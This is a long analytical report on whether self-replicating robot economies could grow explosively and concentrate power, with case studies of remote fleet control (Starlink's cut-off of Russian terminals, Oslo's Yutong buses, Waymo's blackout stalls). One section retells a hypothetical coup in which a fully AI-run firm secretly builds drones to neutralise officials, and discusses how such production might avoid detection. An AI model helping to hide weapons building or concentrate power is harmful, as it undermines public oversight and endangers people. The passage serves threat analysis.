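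The United States reacted faster in 2025. Three months after China introduced its magnet licences, the US Department of Defense agreed to buy a stake in the American mining company MP Materials and guaranteed it a minimum price. MP Materials plans to open its large new magnet factory in 2028, so a robot maker that loses its Chinese supply before then will have few other suppliers.

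## What happens when robots build robots

If robots could do all the work of making robots, a company's growth would no longer depend on how many workers it could hire, and each batch of robots could help make the next. No such closed loop exists today, and Binder (2026) acknowledges in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that the factories and machines for it do not yet exist. But he expects one to grow very fast after AGI (artificial general intelligence) arrives, by which he means AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost.

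Robots that build robots would work across much of the economy. Some would mine and refine metals, others would turn the metals into motors, reducers and chips, and others would assemble finished robots. Construction robots would build the factories and power stations for the next round. The owner could sell some of the new robots and use the rest to make more. If people still had to do one of these steps, the speed at which they could do it would eventually limit robot production.

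### The arithmetic of doubling

If a stock of robots doubles at a steady pace, its size after *t* years is

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/T),

where N₀ is the number at the start and T is the doubling time in years. With a doubling time of one year, 1,000 robots become 2,000 after a year and about a million after ten.

Suppose two countries each begin with 1,000 robots and double them every year, but one begins two years earlier. When the later country begins, the earlier one already has 4,000 robots, or 80% of their combined total. Its share stays at 80% as long as both keep doubling every year. The same head start gives a smaller share when growth is slower. If both stocks doubled every three years, the earlier country would have 61%.

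In the long run, a faster pace matters more than a head start. Suppose an actor has 1% of the world's robots and doubles them every year, while everyone else's stock doubles every three years. The two stocks are equal when

1 × 2^t = 99 × 2^(t/3),

which gives t = 1.5 × log₂ 99, or about 9.9 years. The small actor has 9% of the world's robots after five years, half after ten and 91% after fifteen. But this result is very sensitive to the small actor's doubling time:

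| Small actor's doubling time | Time until it draws level |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 10 years |
| 20 months | 25 years |
| 2 years | 40 years |
| 3 years | never |

### Where a one-year doubling time comes from

The world's stock of robots most recently doubled in six years, according to *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a Forethought research note by Davidson and Hadshar. They use "industrial explosion" to mean the very fast growth in physical production that could follow once machines can do all the work of making more machines. They expect it to happen in three stages.

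At first, people would still do the manual work, but AI would direct them, perhaps through cameras and earpieces. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that physical output would rise about tenfold at this stage. They think AI direction could double each worker's output, better-run firms could triple output again, and office workers moving into manual jobs could roughly double the total. Robots would then take over the physical work, including building more robots. Finally, nanotechnology, meaning very small machines, might build things faster still, much as bacteria reproduce faster than large animals.

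Davidson and Hadshar estimate the initial doubling time of the robot stage in two ways, first by comparing what factories produce with the value of the buildings and equipment they use. US manufacturers produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital (the note misprints both figures as billions), so making as much capital as they already had would take about two years. This estimate leaves out labour costs and some construction delays, but robots could work through the night, and highly capable AI managers might cut the time by a factor of two to four. They settle on about a year or less.

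They also estimate how long a humanoid robot would take to earn back its cost. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours at twice the pace would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. But fast growth would require new factories, and building them in weeks would be extremely expensive, so they lengthen the estimate to between one and two years. Cheap AI labour in design and management might then halve that, bringing the estimate back to about a year.

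The agreement between these two estimates is weak evidence. Both reach one year only after large adjustments based on judgement, and both assume AI that can control a robot as well as people control their own bodies. The note is also inconsistent. Its main text puts the first doubling at around a year, but its appendix ends with "a few years". Davidson and Hadshar call it rough. They cite solar panels, smartphones and electric cars as slower precedents, with numbers that have doubled about every two years.

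Davidson and Hadshar expect later doublings to come faster, because goods usually get cheaper as manufacturers make more of them. Across the whole economy, production has to double about three times before costs halve. Computer chips have improved much faster than that, and some energy technologies much more slowly. If robots cost half as much to make, the same robots could produce twice as many each year, which would halve the doubling time. They expect the doubling time to halve after every one to five doublings.

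Suppose the doubling time halves after every three doublings, and the first doubling takes a year. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take 18 months, and the three after that take nine months. If this continued forever, the stock of robots would double infinitely many times within six years, which is impossible, so something must stop it. Davidson and Hadshar look to biology for a limit and suggest that robots might eventually double in days or weeks, since fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. But they warn that if one kind of equipment stayed expensive, it could hold back everything else.

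### Binder's growth model

Binder uses much more detailed data. The US government publishes input-output tables that record what every industry buys from every other, such as the electricity and ore that go into aluminium and the aluminium that goes into aircraft. The 2017 tables, the most recent full set, cover 402 industries, and companion tables list the equipment and buildings each industry holds. Binder combines these tables with the mathematician John von Neumann's method for calculating the fastest rate at which an economy can grow when it can produce all its own inputs, including its workers.

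A made-up economy with only one product shows how the method works. Suppose that each dollar of yearly output uses up 40 cents of materials and power, wears out 5 cents of equipment, and requires a dollar's worth of equipment to be in place. The owners can add the remaining 55 cents to their equipment, so

growth rate = (1 − 0.40 − 0.05) / 1 = 0.55 a year.

Output then doubles in about 15 months. With hundreds of industries, the calculation involves finding the mix of products that lets them all grow together at the highest rate. An industry that lagged would leave the others short of what it makes.

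Binder finds that a fully automated economy using 2017 production methods would double its output roughly every year, or in well under two years with construction delays. If it reinvested only half its output and people consumed the rest, it would double every 20 months. His technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), shows how the answer changes as he adds costs one at a time. Its growth rates imply these doubling times:

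| Costs included, each row adding to the last | Factories keep today's hours | Factories run day and night |
|---|---|---|
| None, with free robot and AI labour | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computers | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Costlier mining and energy | 1.4 years | 1.0 year |
| Construction delays | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| People consume about half of output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

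Consumption slows growth more than anything else in the table, so governments that can hold it down could have an advantage. In Binder's example, two countries start at the same size, but one reinvests everything and the other reinvests half. After two years, the first produces about twice as much. In the comments on the series, one reader doubted that growth could continue once people had all the goods they wanted, asking who would buy a car every other day. Another replied that the owners of the machines might be in an arms race, which has no natural limit. On that view, growth would be fastest where owners wanted power more than customers.

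The first few years would be slower than the table suggests, because the economy would have to shift towards machinery and construction. In the fastest-growing mix, machinery's share of output rises from 1.1% to 17% and construction's from under 5% to almost 20%. In the second part of the series, Binder models this transition, using energy production as a rough measure of the whole economy. If factories ran day and night, new plants took half a year to come into use and half of output went into investment, energy production would double in 4.3 years and double again in another 2.3. Redesigning production around robots could later speed up growth, and the third part estimates a doubling time of four to eight months.

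Binder's figures are best read as a limit on what current production methods could do if AI and robots could replace every worker. They don't show when that might happen or who would own the machines.

### What could slow the loop

Ordinary metals would probably not slow growth much. Miners would have to dig poorer ores, and Binder estimates that copper, nickel, lead and zinc might need two to three times as much mining equipment per tonne. But metals are such a small part of the economy that this would lower the growth rate only from about 0.79 to 0.77 a year. In a discussion of *The Industrial Explosion*, one participant argued that raw materials had never stopped growth before, since more workers and machines can also extract more. This is somewhat reassuring, but past growth was far slower.

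Energy matters more. Binder estimates that building an economy four times the size of today's would use up most of the world's oil. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. If the economy ran on solar or nuclear electricity instead, it could double in about a year and a half, not counting construction delays. The solar estimate includes only four hours of battery storage, which Binder agreed was too little when a reader questioned it, so doubling would probably take longer with solar. The fourth part of the series explains why power can limit the growth of the whole economy, which can't grow faster than an essential industry can earn back the cost of its equipment.

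Averages can also hide a shortage of one specialised product. A reader suggested that advanced chips might be the main constraint, because chip factories are complex and take a long time to build. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the equipment a robot economy needs, but conceded that a broad industry category could conceal a bottleneck. This matters for the distribution of power because a country that is the only maker of a cheap component could stop the loop by withholding it, even if the component barely shows up in the tables.

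The tables cover things that industries produce, so they leave out land. Robot factories need little of it, judging by Epoch AI's floor-space estimate, but mines and solar farms need much more, and all three need permits. Binder expects regulation to slow construction but doubts that it could stop it, because a ban in one American state would send the factories to another. The same argument applies to countries, and a government that granted permits quickly could gain a larger share of the world's robots.

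Companies would also take time to adopt the technology. Binder thinks a few years' delay hardly matters when nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. This is fair if the question is whether fast growth happens at all, but the delay could be decisive between rivals. If the number of robots doubled every year, a country that adopted them two years later than its competitor would have a quarter as many.

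### The economists' objection

Many economists expect much slower growth because some tasks will resist automation. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) describes production as a chain of "weak links", in which every task is necessary and an unlimited supply of one can't make up for a shortage of another.

Suppose machines did 95% of tasks in unlimited quantities while output from the other 5% stayed the same. On their formula, total output would rise by a factor of

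20^(σ/(1 − σ)),

where σ measures how easily one task can substitute for another. With their preferred value of 0.3, output would rise only about 3.6 times. From then on, it could grow only as fast as people got better at the remaining tasks.

Binder reaches a different answer for the same 5%. He argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, all the workers freed from other tasks could move to that one, and production could grow 20-fold before it needed more people. The two results differ largely because Jones and Tonetti's formula does not include this shift of workers. Some could probably retrain, but it would take time for a laid-off accountant to become an electrician. Even 20-fold growth is only a little over four doublings, although a country that achieved it alone would have an enormous industrial lead.

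How fast the loop grows also depends on which tasks are hard to automate. Jones and Tonetti's examples include running a kindergarten and helping a confused elderly patient through the night. A robot factory needs neither, so the loop could grow quickly while much of the economy changed slowly. But another of their examples, rewiring a renovated building, is much closer to the work of converting old factories.

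When Jones and Tonetti simulate AI that continues the historical pattern of automation, average income in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would be at a constant growth rate. If machines throughout the economy instead improved as fast as computers have, growth would approach 10% a year by 2040, and full automation would cause explosive growth before 2060. These results are preliminary and depend partly on ChatGPT's estimates of which tasks machines took over in the past. Jones and Tonetti agree with Binder that full automation would lead to explosive growth, but they disagree about how soon full automation will come, if it comes at all.

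*Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026), which summarises a journal article by Jones, expects slower total economic growth. Binder forecasts physical output, which can diverge from GDP. *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (Trammell, 2026) argues that technology could accelerate enormously with little change in measured GDP. Anyone watching for a military build-up would therefore learn more from the output of machinery and electricity than from GDP.

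### Whether fast growth would concentrate power

Fast growth would not by itself give one actor control. Separate companies could own the mines, chip plants and robot factories and trade with each other, as they do now. Rivals could also buy robots and use them to start building their own. A company that wanted to stay ahead would therefore have reason to keep its best robots, or to sell them with software that blocked certain kinds of work.

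An actor could gain power over the whole loop by controlling a single chokepoint, without owning the rest. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) makes the related point that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring its dangers sooner, because damage to one link can disrupt the whole chain.

A new loop might not cost much to start. In a simplified calculation, Binder imagines investors putting 13% of US GDP each year into a separate, fully automated sector that reinvests everything it makes. Total output doubles in about five years. If they put in only 0.1% of GDP each year, it doubles in about twelve years. That investment is currently about $30 billion a year, which large companies can afford. But the calculation assumes that the new sector can buy whatever it needs and that nobody taxes it, regulates it or breaks it up.

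Davidson considers whole countries in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). If all countries grow at the same steady rate, their shares of world output stay the same. But if growth speeds up as an economy gets larger, the largest economy pulls further ahead every year. Trade makes it harder for any one country to pull ahead, because countries that trade freely grow somewhat like a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the rest of the world could outgrow it by trading together.

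A country or bloc would therefore need more than half of world output before it could leave the rest behind. Davidson thinks an AI lead might give the United States that much. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a comparable rise would take the United States from 25% to about 70%. That is roughly the share it would have if its output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's (a 25% share can't itself rise eightfold). The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

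Cutting off trade would reduce output, because no country makes everything it needs. Davidson imagines that a sudden break might cut it everywhere to a third of its former level. An economy that then doubled every year would recover in about 19 months, so a determined government might accept the loss. But other countries could retaliate by withholding the goods it needed most, such as rare-earth magnets or chipmaking equipment. The actor with 1% of the world's robots would need 40 years to catch up instead of ten if retaliation lengthened its doubling time from one year to two.

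Davidson finds the spread of technology a stronger objection. The leading country has to invent things, while others can copy them, hire people who understand them, or take apart a robot they have bought. He also expects American AI companies to sell their services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. If an American AI system directed German workers in German factories, the resulting robots would be in Germany. He tentatively concludes that one country could outgrow the world only through a large, coordinated effort to stop this spread, which might follow a coup or an agreement among allies to exclude authoritarian states.

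One reader of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* thought Davidson overestimated how much copying would help rivals. Spies and departing employees pass on secrets at human speed, so if the leader's research ran 100 times faster than normal, rivals would receive technology that was already badly out of date. This is a serious objection if AI speeds up research that much, but it applies less to factories, because the country that invents a robot design and the country that later copies it may both take years to build the plants.

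*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, simulates a contest between a leader and a follower thousands of times under different assumptions. In some runs, the follower copies the leader and catches up. In others, the leader's profits pay for more hardware, and wider use of its AI produces data that improve the AI, so the gap keeps growing. Sytsma finds that the follower can do far more about a small gap than a large one, and that intervention works better against a lead based on accumulated hardware than against one based on AI that rapidly improves itself. The model assumes that AI can fully replace human labour and works reliably, so it can't show how likely either outcome is.

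A single company would find it harder to outgrow the world. Davidson supposes that a firm with a monopoly on the best AI acquires $1 trillion of factories, machines and other physical capital, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. If the firm's capital doubled every month, it would reach $512 trillion after nine months. If it doubled every year, it would take more than eight and a half years to reach $400 trillion, even if the rest of the world's capital didn't grow. The firm would also have to keep its monopoly and avoid government intervention throughout. Davidson thinks this is unlikely, though he later judged it more plausible if AI first improves itself very rapidly.

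### Secret weapons production

A company that used its robots to make weapons could threaten a government long before it outgrew the world economy. Forethought's paper on AI-enabled coups describes a hypothetical firm whose AI systems take over its research and then the rest of its work, until it has no human employees. It raises trillions of dollars and builds huge numbers of factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break up the company, its chief executive orders the robots to make tiny drones that "neutralise" key military and government officials. Thousands of drones then patrol the capital while the chief executive claims to be acting head of state.

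The factories in this scenario would be impossible to hide, but it might be possible to hide the weapons. Ten thousand small drones would be less than a thousandth of the number made worldwide in 2025, and a large drone maker could already produce that many. The difficult parts would be arming and testing them, directing them against well-protected targets, and keeping the army from responding.

Robots would help a chief executive build a private army mainly by making it easier to keep secret. Building one now takes many people and a long time, and Forethought argues that somebody would notice and stop it. If AI designed the weapons and robots made them, the chief executive might not need to tell anyone. Faster design would also give outsiders less time to discover the plan.

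Secret weapons production would still leave some evidence. A factory that supposedly made household robots would have no ordinary reason to buy explosives or detonators, and weapons tests are hard to conceal near other people. Unexplained orders for motors, batteries and cameras could also alert suppliers. But a company that made more of its own parts would leave fewer of these clues, and one that made them all would have no parts suppliers to notice its orders or cut it off. Satellites and electricity meters could still show that the factory was busy, but to learn what it was making, inspectors would probably have to go inside and check the robots' work records against the materials used.

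Forethought proposes substantial government oversight of weapons research once AI makes that research powerful enough, and would bar companies and small groups of officials from pursuing it alone. The restriction on officials matters because a head of state could misuse military procurement to build a personal guard, and inspectors who reported only to that leader would offer little protection. Inspections would also have to keep pace with production. An annual inspection would find twice as many robots as the last one if a company's total doubled every year, but 4,096 times as many if it doubled every month.

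## How software and hosting let one operator direct many machines

Suppose the logistics firm now has 200 humanoids in its warehouse, all connected to one operator. The operator's power over them depends on what each robot needs from the servers and what the designers made it do when the connection fails.

### From login to remote stop

The operator must first be able to tell the robots apart. The manufacturer usually gives each robot a serial number and its own secret key at the factory, ideally stored in a chip that never releases the key. The operator's server holds a matching record. A robot keeps its key when it loses its connection, but it can't use the key to log in once the operator has deleted the record.

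When someone switches a robot on, it contacts the operator's server and uses its key to prove which robot it is. The server then issues a temporary pass. The operator can refuse a pass to one robot, to every robot in a country, or to any customer who hasn't paid. If the robot's software won't run without a valid pass, how long it keeps working after a server failure depends on how long its pass lasts. Robots with month-long passes could carry on for weeks, while robots with one-hour passes might all stop within an hour.

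A connected robot sends telemetry, a stream of measurements such as its position, battery charge and motor temperatures, sometimes with camera images. The operator can monitor all 200 robots this way. If the link fails, the operator can no longer monitor the fleet, but the robots can usually store the data and keep working.

A program called a fleet manager decides which robot fetches which box and keeps two robots from blocking the same aisle. The operator can use it to send a robot somewhere, hold it back or close off an area. A robot that loses its connection to the fleet manager can normally finish its current job, but then it must wait unless a computer in the building can assign work instead.

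For an over-the-air update, the operator picks the robots and sends them a file, often starting with a few machines in case something goes wrong. Each robot checks the file's signature, which covers a short fingerprint of the whole file, so the check fails if even one character has changed. The robot can do this offline. The check shows only who approved the software, not whether it is safe. A robot that receives no updates keeps its old version, which becomes a risk if someone finds a security flaw in it. Many devices also block a return to an earlier version, so an owner who dislikes an update may be stuck with it.

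The operator may also be able to stop the robots remotely, but a stop message can't arrive if the link is down, so designers often add a timer. The server sends a short signal every second or so, and a robot that receives nothing for a set time stops by itself. With a two-second timer, a robot moving at 1.5 metres a second would travel three metres before it began to brake. The timer protects people from a robot nobody is supervising, but it also lets anyone who breaks the link stop the fleet without a password or signing key. The emergency button on the robot's body should work whether or not the link is up.

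### Robots that think on board and robots that don't

A robot's control model is the software that turns what the robot senses into movement. Part of this software has to run on the robot. A humanoid might correct its balance every 5 milliseconds. If a message takes 50 milliseconds to reach a data centre and return, ten corrections will be due before the first answer arrives. A developer can leave less urgent work to a remote server, such as working out that "clear the table" means picking up the cups first.

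A robot with its whole control model on board keeps its skills when the connection drops, although it may receive no new tasks. A robot that relies on remote planning can still stay upright and stop safely, but it can't decide what to do next.

When the model runs remotely, the operator can also replace it overnight on its own servers, changing how every robot behaves without sending any of them an update. The signature check never takes place because no new software reaches the robots, and owners cannot keep the old version.

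Developers have run robot models both on the robots and on remote computers. Figure AI said in 2025 that its Helix model ran entirely on computers inside its humanoids. Google DeepMind announced its Gemini Robotics model in March 2025 and, three months later, a version that could run on the robot, which is useful in places with poor network connections.

### Why a few operators end up with large fleets

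Most of the cost of running a robot fleet doesn't depend on its size. Suppose the software costs $50 million a year to develop, and each robot adds $500 a year for data, storage and support. An operator with 1,000 robots then spends $50,500 per robot each year, while one with 100,000 spends $1,000. A newcomer with 1,000 robots would need either investors willing to accept losses for a long time or customers willing to pay about fifty times as much.

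Larger fleets also reveal rare problems sooner. If a fault occurs once in a million working hours and each robot works 4,000 hours a year, a fleet of 1,000 robots will have the fault about four times a year and a fleet of 100,000 about 400 times. The advantage shrinks as data accumulate, because engineers learn much less from the 400th example of a fault than from the fourth.

Customers then find it expensive to leave. If retraining staff, reconnecting the stock system and repeating safety tests cost $5,000 per robot, the warehouse would pay $1 million to move its 200 robots to another operator. If a rival charged $1,000 less per robot each year, the warehouse would save $200,000 annually and need five years to recover that cost. By then, many of the robots might need replacing.

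Some very large buyers avoid depending on an outside operator by running their own fleets. Amazon, which said in 2025 that it had deployed its millionth warehouse robot, directs its robots with its own software. This still puts a million robots under one company's control.

### Hosting, control models and open alternatives

Going into 2026, Amazon had about 29% of the world market for rented cloud infrastructure, Microsoft 20% and Google 13%. No other company had more than about 4%. These shares give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index between 1,400 and 1,600, below the highly concentrated range. But all three companies are American, and the index rises to at least 62² = 3,844 if they are counted as one supplier, as with China's robot makers. China is a partial exception, because Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent host much of what runs there.

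These are shares of all cloud spending, of which robots are a tiny part, and they don't show how quickly an operator could change hosts. An operator that uses only basic servers might switch in weeks, while one that has built its software around a host's own databases and AI tools could need a year or more. The effect of losing a host also depends on the robot. When part of Amazon's cloud failed in November 2020, the app for Roomba vacuum cleaners failed too, but the button on top of a Roomba starts it without the app.

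It's much harder to say how concentrated control models are, because many robot makers don't disclose whose model their machines use. Tesla and Figure AI keep theirs for their own robots. Several other developers have published open models that anyone can download and run, including Physical Intelligence's π0, Nvidia's GR00T N1 and Hugging Face's SmolVLA, all released in 2025. SmolVLA is small enough to run on an ordinary computer. The layer underneath also has an open-source option, the Robot Operating System (ROS), a collection of software begun in 2007 that passes messages between a robot's sensors, motors and programs.

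An owner who has downloaded an open model can keep using it even if its developer goes bankrupt or a government bans further exports. That removes one possible chokepoint. But the owner may still need the signing key to install the model on the robot. A company can lock a finished robot even if it uses the open-source software ROS throughout. Someone also has to adapt the model to that robot's arms and cameras and test that it's safe.

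Open models are therefore most useful on open hardware, which is one reason American researchers like Unitree's development robots. For a warehouse, the main benefit of open models may be bargaining power, because an operator is less likely to double its prices if customers have a working alternative, even a somewhat worse one.

### How SpaceX cut off Russia's Starlink terminals

Starlink is a satellite internet service run by SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. In February 2026 SpaceX cut off the Starlink terminals that Russian forces were using in Ukraine, some of them mounted on attack drones. SpaceX had never officially supplied Starlink to Russia. According to *1 Month In, How Has Starlink Shutdown Impacted Russia's War Effort?* (Kitachayev, 2026), the terminals reached Russian troops through grey-market supply chains. The Insider's *No connection* adds that buyers activated the accounts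 in the names of front people in third countries. According to UNITED24 Media's *Starlink cutoff reportedly leaves Russian troops vulnerable as Ukraine attacks*, evidence of this had emerged by 2024, and SpaceX disabled hundreds of terminals that summer, but many remained.

Russian developers then began putting Starlink terminals on drones. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026) describes how this changed the Molniya, a cheap drone made partly of plywood and foam with an average range of 30 kilometres. With Starlink, its pilots could steer it in real time and hit vehicles up to 100 kilometres behind the front, and conventional jamming was less effective against it. In mid-January Russian forces also began flying the larger BM-35 with Starlink, which reportedly raised its range from 200 kilometres to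 as much as 500.

On 27 January drones hit a passenger train in the Kharkiv region, killing at least five people. The Insider calls the attack the formal pretext for Ukraine's campaign against Russian use of Starlink. But Serhiy Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence ministry, thought the drones had probably used a mesh network, in which each drone passes signals on to the next, though he considered Starlink possible.

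By 31 January terminals in Ukraine had a speed limit, which The Insider puts at 90 km/h and an analyst whom Kitachayev interviewed in March put at 70 km/h. The BM-35 flies at 150 to 200 km/h, well above both figures. On 1 February Musk wrote in a post reproduced by TechSpot that the steps against unauthorised Russian use seemed to have worked. The next day the Ukrainian defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced a whitelist under which SpaceX would disconnect every terminal in Ukraine that its user had not registered. On 5 February Fedorov said that the first registered military terminals were working and the Russian ones were blocked.

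The whitelist controlled access at login. Soldiers registered through the army's battle-management system, and civilians through public service centres or a government website. This was risky for Ukraine because its own troops had bought many terminals privately. In Euromaidan Press' *Can Starlink block Russian drones?* (2026), one service member said half the equipment was "off the books". But registration seems to have gone well. *Russians cut off from the Starlink system* (2026), a report by the Polish state research centre OSW, cites Beskrestnov as saying that the vast majority of Ukrainian users had registered and that there were no serious problems.

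### What the cut-off did to drones, assaults and territory

The evidence is strongest for the effect on drones. Rubikon, a Russian drone unit that had been publishing footage of strikes deep behind the front, posted no such videos after the start of February, according to The Insider. Ukrainian soldiers noticed that the Molniya drones attacking supplies in the Dnipropetrovsk region had disappeared. A Ukrainian reconnaissance operator told Kyiv Post that artillery and mortar fire also fell sharply on the day of the shutdown. Most of this testimony is Ukrainian, but Russian pro-war bloggers complained about the same thing and had no obvious reason to exaggerate a Ukrainian success. Russia's deputy defence minister denied that the loss had affected drone operations.

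The figures for ground assaults are not very convincing. Ukraine's General Staff recorded 338 combat engagements on 1 February and never more than 200 a day from 2 to 8 February. But The Insider also gives an average of about 180 a day for January and February, so 1 February was unusually violent and the week after it was fairly normal. If the whitelist took full effect on 5 February, it also can't explain a fall on the 2nd, although the speed limit might have contributed. UNITED24 Media, evidently counting differently, reports 56 attacks on 5 February against 80 to 110 on earlier days.

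Ukraine also regained about 200 square kilometres in the southeast within days, according to an Agence France-Presse calculation cited by Kyiv Post and based on data from the Institute for the Study of War. Ukrainian media reported up to 300, and a more cautious estimate for part of the area was 49. The estimates vary partly because neither army fully held some of the land. DeepState, a Ukrainian mapping project, marked the recaptured areas as a grey zone. Over the last two weeks of February, Ukraine took more land than it lost, for the first time since 2023.

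The loss of Starlink can't fully explain these gains. Russian troops lost the service along the entire front, but OSW reports that in the same week they advanced towards Sloviansk, captured the town of Shakhove and recovered parts of Kupiansk. Ukraine had moved large forces to the southern sectors where it did best. Bad weather also made it harder for Russian commanders to see what was happening, according to UNITED24 Media's *Starlink blackouts disrupt Russian frontline operations, Ukraine says*. Moscow was also restricting Telegram, the messaging app its soldiers relied on, and Kolomychenko (2026) calls the combination a double blow in *How Will the Loss of Starlink and Telegram Impact Russia's Military?*

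A better test would compare Russian units that had depended heavily on Starlink with similar units that had not, before and after the cut-off. Nobody outside the two armies is likely to have the data. The cut-off very probably ended most Starlink-guided drone strikes and slowed Russian coordination, but how much it helped Ukraine regain land is uncertain.

### A company and a state acting together

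SpaceX could disconnect any terminal, but where the two armies' positions were mixed together, a terminal's location didn't always show whose it was. Ukraine could identify its own side's terminals but couldn't switch off the others. Once Ukraine supplied a list of its terminals and SpaceX enforced it, they could cut off the other army's terminals in a few days, which two years of shelling individual terminals had not achieved.

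Ukraine got this result by asking SpaceX, without the legal authority over the company that Farrell and Newman thought a state would need to exploit a network hub. This was quick, but it left the decision with SpaceX, and Musk had decided against Ukraine before. The Insider recounts that, according to Reuters' sources, Musk ordered a shutdown during Ukraine's counter-offensive in the Kherson region in autumn 2022 because he feared a Russian nuclear response. It says Musk also had the service turned off for Ukrainian naval drones near Crimea. Musk disputes that account, saying the service there was never on and that he refused a request to activate it.

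Ukraine depends on Starlink much more than Russia did. About 200,000 terminals operate in the country, and its army communicates mainly through Starlink. The Kyiv Independent's *Don't believe in fairy tales* notes that a political standoff with Musk in spring 2025 had already made Ukraine worry about its access. Months after Russia was cut off, Aris (2026), in *Russia builds Rassvet satellite network to replace lost Starlink access*, still thought that Musk alone was deciding the contest over satellite communications above the battlefield.

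### How Russian forces adapted

Russian forces began replacing Starlink within days. By 9 February, Beskrestnov said, they were sending large numbers of terminals for Russia's own Yamal and Express satellites to the front. These satellites are geostationary, orbiting about 36,000 kilometres up, and a signal takes roughly a quarter of a second to reach one and return to the ground. A drone's video and the pilot's correction each make that trip, so the pilot loses about half a second when steering around an obstacle. A drone flying at 150 km/h covers about 20 metres in that time. Starlink's satellites orbit at around 550 kilometres, so the two trips together can take less than a hundredth of a second.

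The Yamal dishes were also large, expensive and easy to spot. Soldiers complained that they had to realign them after wind or snow, and that setting one up required a code from the internet, which they didn't have. Other units went back to radios and field telephones or laid fibre-optic cable. CEPA, a Washington think tank, describes chains of modems and relay stations a couple of kilometres apart. Ukrainian drone operators attacked the soldiers who put up the antennas.

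Some Russians tried to get back onto Starlink by paying Ukrainians to register terminals for them. One Russian drone channel reported 200 successful attempts. A Ukrainian hacker group offered a fake registration service, through which it collected the locations of nearly 2,500 Russian terminals and almost $6,000 in payments.

Drones were harder to reconnect than command posts. Mesh networks let Russia continue long-range attacks with Shahed drones, but an operator has to fly many suitably equipped drones together to maintain the signal. In the Zaporizhzhia area, Russian forces made fewer strikes with remotely piloted drones and dropped more glide bombs. Estimates of how long a proper replacement would take ranged from about three months to six months or more.

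The intended replacement is Rassvet, a Russian network of low-orbit satellites. Russia launched 16 in March 2026, and 12 had reached their working altitude by the end of July, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia's Starlink rival Rassvet is operational over Ukraine* (2026). They provided at least two periods of coverage a day, each a little over an hour long, or perhaps a tenth of the time. By October, Russian forces were using Rassvet to steer drones while Starlink was faltering for Ukraine, according to Kirichenko's *As Starlink Falters for Ukraine, Russia's Rival Rassvet Network Is Already Flying* (2026). Ukrainian military intelligence confirmed in November that Russia was using it for military communications, according to Flynn's *Russia using own version of Starlink for military comms over Ukraine* (2026). But in *Russia's Starlink Rival Faces Problems In Orbit And Threats On The Ground*,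 Gutterman points to faulty satellites and a shortage of ground terminals, and thinks a full replacement could be years away.

Starlink was therefore a chokepoint for Russia's fast, long-range drones for at least several months, but it was much less important for a headquarters with a cable connection.

### Remote access to Oslo's buses

Operators and manufacturers often have powers they have never used. In 2025 Ruter, which runs public transport in and around Oslo, tested a new electric bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and a three-year-old model from the Dutch firm VDL inside a mountain, where no outside signal could reach them. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that VDL's bus couldn't receive over-the-air updates. Yutong could access the system that controls its bus's battery and power supply through a mobile connection with a Romanian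 SIM card. Ruter concluded that the manufacturer could "in theory" stop the bus or make it unusable.

Ruter found no evidence that Yutong had ever done so. It also ruled out that the manufacturer was watching passengers, because the cameras had no internet connection. The testers found security flaws in a Chinese update platform that Yutong and other companies use, and the platform's provider fixed them.

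Yutong denied that it could control the buses. According to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, the company said it sends updates only with the bus operator's explicit approval, and that these affect only comfort, interface and diagnostic functions. It also said it keeps European Union vehicle data on Amazon's servers in Frankfurt, so a Chinese bus in Europe may also depend on an American host.

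The two accounts are partly about different things. Cutting a bus's power would stop it without giving anyone control of the steering. Yutong's promise to ask for approval concerns how it behaves, while Ruter was testing what the connection allows. Ruter could settle some of this by refusing an update and checking whether Yutong can still install it.

Ruter decided to reduce the risk without getting rid of the buses. All outside communication with a bus's critical systems goes through one connection, so engineers can cut it off fairly easily. They can also hold back incoming updates to inspect them, though this would delay urgent security fixes. Ruter is developing firewalls, and Fortune (2025) reported that it also planned stricter security requirements for future purchases. Ruter wants to act soon because the next generation of buses will connect more of their systems and be harder to isolate.

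### Robotaxis that stopped by accident

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's driverless taxis began to block streets. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and that they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But the cars sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it's safe to go, and so many asked at once that the staff fell behind and some cars sat waiting. The power cut also knocked out cellular networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), which warned that hundreds of stalled driverless taxis could block roads in an earthquake or fire.

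Remote staff can fall behind quickly when many cars need help at once. If 1,000 cars each need help once an hour and each request takes 30 seconds to answer, ten staff can keep up because they can answer 1,200 requests an hour. If a power cut raises the rate to five requests per car each hour, the same ten people fall another 3,800 requests behind every hour, even if the cars' driving software is working perfectly.

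The first stoppages were accidental, but Waymo then stopped the fleet on purpose. When officials asked residents to stay off the streets, it suspended service and directed its cars to pull over and park so that it could bring them back to depots in waves. This central control helped clear the congestion, which it had also helped cause. Waymo later sent the whole fleet an update with more information about power cuts.

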